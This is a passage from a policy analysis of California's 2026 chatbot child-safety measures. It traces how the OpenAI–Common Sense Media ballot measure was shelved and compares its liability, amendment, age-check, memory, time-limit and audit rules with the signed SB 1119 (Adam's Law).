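The coalition's strongest objections concern liability. Bennett and colleagues are right that families could not have enforced the new duties themselves, but the measure preserved families' right to sue over SB 243's original duties. The parents of the 15-year-old in the example might have sued if the company had left out the required break reminders and the omission had harmed her.

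The coalition also describes the state penalties as applying only to procedural violations. That description is too narrow, because the required safeguards included measures against harmful content. However, the maximum penalty would have been the same whether a child died or nobody was harmed.

The letter's charge that the measure appears to prevent class actions depends on one sentence. It said the Attorney General's exclusive power would not stop children, or parents on their behalf, from suing for actual harm under other state laws, provided they sued as individuals and not as part of a class. The sentence did not ban class actions, and the exclusive power covered only the measure's new duties, so a class action under another law, such as negligence law, might have gone ahead. Still, a company could have argued that voters who protected only individual suits meant to exclude class actions.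 This uncertainty would have mattered most if a chatbot did modest harm to many children, since few families would pay for a lawyer to recover a small sum.

Another clause barred anyone from basing a claim under the state's unfair competition law (Section 17200) on a violation of the new duties. The coalition describes this clause correctly, and it is also right that the measure offered no punitive damages, which AB 1064 had allowed. Individuals could still sue under other laws, so the measure did not give companies general immunity.

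### Changing the law later

The joint measure kept the amendment rule from OpenAI's initiative. Amendments would have had to further the measure's purposes, pass each house by a two-thirds vote, and receive the governor's signature. Steyer's initiative had called for a simple majority vote instead.

In his office's *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, Senator Steve Padilla called the agreement a "significant breakthrough" but said he wanted the Legislature to address the issue in public hearings. He also said that putting the law "into the Constitution" would make it unnecessarily hard to revise. However, the joint measure, like OpenAI's initiative, was an initiative statute, and it would have changed the Business and Professions Code, not the Constitution. Padilla had made the same mistake about OpenAI's initiative, and CalMatters made it too.

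LAist made a different mistake in reporting that changes to any voter-approved measure require a two-thirds vote. The California Constitution requires voters to approve such changes by default, so the two-thirds clause gave legislators more freedom than they would have had without it, though much less than they have over laws they pass themselves.

Padilla's practical concern was reasonable, though he was wrong about the legal form. Bennett told KQED, in remarks that LAist published, that legislators couldn't simply "come back and change this in a year or two" as new dangers appeared. They could have done so with enough votes, and AB 1064 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. They could probably also have strengthened SB 243's original duties by a simple majority, because the joint measure left those sections unchanged.

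The requirement to further the measure's purposes would have restricted some changes more than others. A ban on all romantic role-play with minors would have met it easily, since the stated purposes included prohibiting simulated romance. A right for families to sue over the new duties would have been more vulnerable in court. Another stated purpose was to have the Attorney General enforce those duties, so a company could have argued that private lawsuits departed from what voters had approved.

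## Why the measure was shelved and what became law

Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced their joint measure on 9 January 2026 and had dropped it by 12 February, two days after the state cleared them to collect signatures. They turned instead to the Legislature, which passed a law with many of the measure's duties and much stronger enforcement.

### OpenAI's money and Steyer's former allies

OpenAI committed at least $10 million to the campaign, ten times what Steyer's side had initially announced for its own initiative. At the average 2024 cost per signature, $10 million would have paid for the petition drive with almost $2 million left over.

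Backers Steyer and Lehane said at the start that they might withdraw the measure if legislators acted quickly, MEXC reported. Such bargains are common in California. According to Ballotpedia, proponents withdrew six initiatives that had qualified for the ballot in 2024, after reaching compromises with the governor and Legislature or changing strategy.

Steyer lost support over the OpenAI deal among groups that had lobbied alongside him. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said the "first alarm bell" was that Steyer and his organization had negotiated alone with the company, according to LAist. Until then, child-safety and consumer groups had worked together with legislators such as Bauer-Kahan.

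Steyer defended the deal as strategy, saying he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children and parents. Common Sense Media promised to "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". Bennett found the tactics puzzling because he would have expected a campaigner to propose something extremely strong and then use it to bargain in the Legislature. Steyer's own initiative was such a proposal, but he gave it up before the bargaining in Sacramento began. Keeping it, however, would have meant campaigning against a much richer opponent, whose rival measure could have canceled his even if voters approved both.

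### Shelved but never withdrawn

Common Sense Media met with opposing groups in February, and the backers then put the measure on hold to negotiate with the Legislature. The critics had set out their objections in the letter of 4 February, which Common Cause (2026) published. The backers also had only 66 days to gather signatures before the state's suggested deadline.

The best evidence for the date is a joint statement of 12 February by Encode AI, an AI policy group, and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. The two groups welcomed OpenAI's decision "not to go through with the ill-conceived ballot initiative" and promised to oppose any bill that copied it (Fairplay, 2026).

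Neither side formally withdrew its petition. The California Secretary of State lists both as "Failed", with dates of 7 July for the Steyer initiative and 21 August for the joint measure. Hackeling (2026), in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26219*, told county officials that the joint measure's proponent had filed fewer signatures than the law required. The Secretary of State noted that another failed initiative had reached 25 percent of its required signatures, but added no such note to either chatbot measure.

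Hiltachk had until 10 August to submit signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026). The joint petition therefore remained legally open for six months after its backers shelved it.

In March, Encode AI and more than two dozen other groups wrote to OpenAI, asking it to withdraw the initiative completely and dissolve its ballot committee, the legal body that raises and spends money for a measure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the letter, reported on Tuesday, 17 March that the groups had sent it on Wednesday, probably 11 March (EPIC, 2026). The groups told OpenAI that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules." They cited lawsuits against OpenAI by at least seven families over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, and the company's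 own disclosure that more than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

Keeping the committee open could have given OpenAI leverage over legislators. The company had already completed the slow steps of filing, public comment and titling the petition, so it could have resumed collecting signatures without repeating them. If legislators had proposed rules it disliked, it could have threatened to put the joint measure to voters, or offered to withdraw the petition in return for concessions. The threat would have been especially strong because legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to amend the measure once voters had passed it.

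That leverage shrank quickly. On 11 March, 37 days remained before the suggested deadline, so a revived campaign would have needed almost 14,800 valid signatures a day to meet it. After 25 June, the measure could no longer reach the November 2026 ballot, although a completed petition could still have qualified for a later election.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was funding a political action committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. In March the committee emailed child-safety groups asking them to endorse a list of policy priorities. Some of the groups did not know OpenAI was its only funder, and at least two left when they found out. In Gizmodo's *Group pushing age verification requirements for AI turns out to be sneakily*, an unnamed nonprofit leader calls the emails "pretty misleading". The priorities were fairly general and less controversial than the way the committee sought support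 for them.

Gizmodo also suggests that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could benefit personally from age-assurance rules because he heads a company that sells age verification. The law that followed offers only limited support for this suspicion, because it makes companies rely first on age signals from operating systems and app stores, and many would not need to buy a separate service.

### SB 1119 and the talks with companies

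Adam's Law began as Padilla's SB 1119. The March version already proposed to regulate companion chatbots "comprehensively" for children's safety, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 21 April. The Senate then passed the bill 39 to 0.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried AB 2023, the companion bill to SB 1119, which had reached the Senate by mid-June. According to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), both bills aimed to create a framework for protecting children who use companion chatbots. SB 1119 was the one that went to Newsom, after passing through the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed AB 1064.

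Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan presented the final bill together, with Common Sense Media's support. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, they called it the most comprehensive digital protection in the country for children who use chatbots. The Senate approved the final text on 31 August, again by 39 votes to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

OpenAI lobbied throughout. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, worked with the three authors and that the talks were sometimes heated. OpenAI said it had explained how its models work and how chatbots differ from social media, and a spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Forlini's source would not say which points caused the most dispute, so it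 is hard to know which provisions each company won or lost.

O'Leary endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, three days before the final vote, and again on LinkedIn after it passed. OpenAI (2026) presents the bill as building on the company's earlier work, including the joint measure. The law's wording partly supports that claim, since its rules on discouraging breaks, soliciting gifts and testing safety controls with parents and children closely follow the joint measure's text.

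### OpenAI's change of approach to state laws

A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that separate state laws would cause confusion and make compliance too burdensome. Forlini reports that Lehane wrote favorably in 2025 about congressional proposals for a moratorium on such laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed state regulation of AI.

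Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI wanted legislators to expand the safeguards in SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models. O'Leary said she believed Adam's Law would "set the standard for AI youth safety". Lehane had similarly hoped in January that the joint measure would become a model for other states.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer this approach once stopping state laws looked unlikely. If other states copy a law that the company helped write, it can use the same safeguards in all of them. Encode AI and Fairplay had objected to the ballot measure because they did not want the industry "writing its own rules". That concern also applies to private talks over a bill, but legislators controlled this bill's text and added several provisions that OpenAI had left out of the joint measure.

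### How the signed law compares with the joint measure

In the table below, the column for the joint measure follows Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), and the column for Adam's Law follows the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Joint measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination |
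| Romantic role-play | Restricted only if sexual or if it materially interferes with real relationships | Reasonable measures against any simulated romantic interest in a child |
| Age assurance | Company's own estimate or an outside age signal | Outside age signal first, or child protections for all users |
| Crisis alerts to parents | On by default for linked accounts | One of two permitted responses |
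| Time limits | Parents may set them | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audits | Every year after the Attorney General adopts regulations | First by 2029 for existing products, then every two years |
| Family lawsuits over the new duties | No | Yes, for actual harm from certain violations |
| Maximum state penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false information | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
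| Start of main duties | 180 days after enactment | 1 July 2027 |

The wider definition of harm addresses the critics' main objection to the joint measure. A company must now consider whether its chatbot could cause a child severe emotional harm, even without physical injury. The definition also covers foreseeable accidents, such as a broken neck from a stunt that a chatbot suggested. However, the emotional harm must be foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so a company could argue that the definition excludes distress that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer.

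The law also returns to SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so its new duties apply to a smart speaker that sustains a relationship with a child. The joint measure would have exempted all voice assistants.

The romance rule is much broader too. In the earlier example, a 15-year-old spends an hour every evening with a chatbot that plays her boyfriend. Adam's Law requires the company to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". It no longer matters whether the conversation is sexual or whether she still sees her friends. The company must also try to prevent the chatbot from claiming a special relationship with her or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

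The time limits would not end her evening conversations, because she stays within the hour. But the chatbot could not, by default, remember what she told it the night before, and it could not send her notifications asking her to return. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. The joint measure gave parents tools for time limits and memory but did not require protective defaults for either.

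The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can return to stored conversations if the company does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. A company may also turn on memory for them by default if it has effective controls to stop earlier conversations from weakening its safeguards.

### Stronger enforcement

If the company fails to take reasonable measures and the girl suffers actual harm, she or her parents can sue for damages and legal fees. Emotional harm counts only if it is serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Unlike the Steyer initiative, the law guarantees no minimum award. Families cannot sue over breaches of the rules on age checks, audits or the sale of children's data, though public prosecutors can. They can sue over advertising only if the company failed to take reasonable measures against prohibited advertisements in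 the chat itself.

Adam's Law is also clearer about how to count violations for penalties, because it counts each affected child. For a missing safeguard that affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million for negligence and $150 million for an intentional violation. Under the joint measure, a court could have counted the same failure as a single violation. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some other local prosecutors can seek penalties under Adam's Law.

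Like the joint measure, the law creates new duties but bars private claims under the unfair competition law based on them. It omits the joint measure's sentence about individual suits that had raised doubts about class actions, and it expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. The Legislature can amend the law by a simple majority, which the joint measure would not have allowed.

### Where the joint measure was stricter

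Adam's Law is weaker than the joint measure on crisis alerts. The measure would have required companies, by default, to alert linked parents to a material risk of severe harm. Under the new law, the company must first determine there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. Even then, it can give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead of alerting the parent.

If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This could help a family in the Raines' position find out what happened, but it does not warn them beforehand.

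The new law requires less frequent audits than the joint measure would have, but it sets a firm deadline of 1 January 2029 for the first audit of existing products. After that, a company needs an audit every two years and before releasing a substantially modified chatbot that it has itself assessed as riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That may leave out smaller firms whose main product is companionship, even though concern about such products began the dispute.

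Parents will learn more about individual companies than critics of the joint measure had feared, because each company must post a high-level summary of its audit on its own website. The Attorney General will also receive a summary, but can obtain the full report only "for cause". The joint measure would have sent every full report to the Attorney General automatically.

A more immediate problem is a probable six-month gap in some protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward users whom a company knows to be minors, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Unless another law applies in the meantime, companies won't have to provide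 these protections. SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol and its general rule on disclosing that a chatbot is artificial will remain in force.

### Age checks, privacy and untested rules

The age rules are likely to remain controversial because they affect adults as well as children. A company must first use the age signals that AB 1043 requires from operating systems and app stores. These signals are based on the age or birth date someone enters when setting up a device, so most users do not have to show identification or scan their faces. However, a 14-year-old who enters a false birth date may pass as an adult. If no signal is available, the company must use the age test in California's law on addictive social media feeds, and that test could require more personal information.

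A company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the child protections. The two-hour daily limit would then apply to adults too, unless the company actually knew they were 18 or over. Few companies with many adult users are likely to do this.

Companies can also exclude minors, which exempts them from most of the duties. They must still follow the age rules and publish a description of how they do so, and prosecutors can penalize them if they do not. Forlini's claim that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18 is therefore too broad.

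This exemption gives companies a reason to shut teenagers out, which was Newsom's objection to AB 1064. The incentive is weaker this time because companies that admit teenagers only have to take reasonable measures against harmful replies, whereas AB 1064 would have required them to offer chatbots that were not foreseeably capable of such replies.

OpenAI responds to concerns about access mainly by saying that the law combines strong protections with continued use for learning. The time limits fit that description poorly because they contain no exception for schoolwork. A student who spends two hours on an essay with ChatGPT could lose access for the rest of the day unless a parent has changed the setting.

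In its letter, OpenAI also defends memory as "integral" to a safe product, partly because it helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns. The law already allows for this by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. OpenAI's argument that memory makes ChatGPT a better tutor is stronger, because that exception would not cover a pupil's progress in algebra. The company told Newsom it hoped further study would provide opportunities to "improve key provisions".

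Other rules will depend on how courts read them. Companies must take reasonable measures against praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but it is unclear how warmly a chatbot tutor may praise a nervous ten-year-old's first poem. A company could also challenge this rule on free-speech grounds, the risk MultiState identified in the Steyer initiative. Companies may also use children's data to "provide or maintain" a product. A company might argue that this covers training a new model on children's conversations, while a prosecutor could reply that the chatbot already works without that training.
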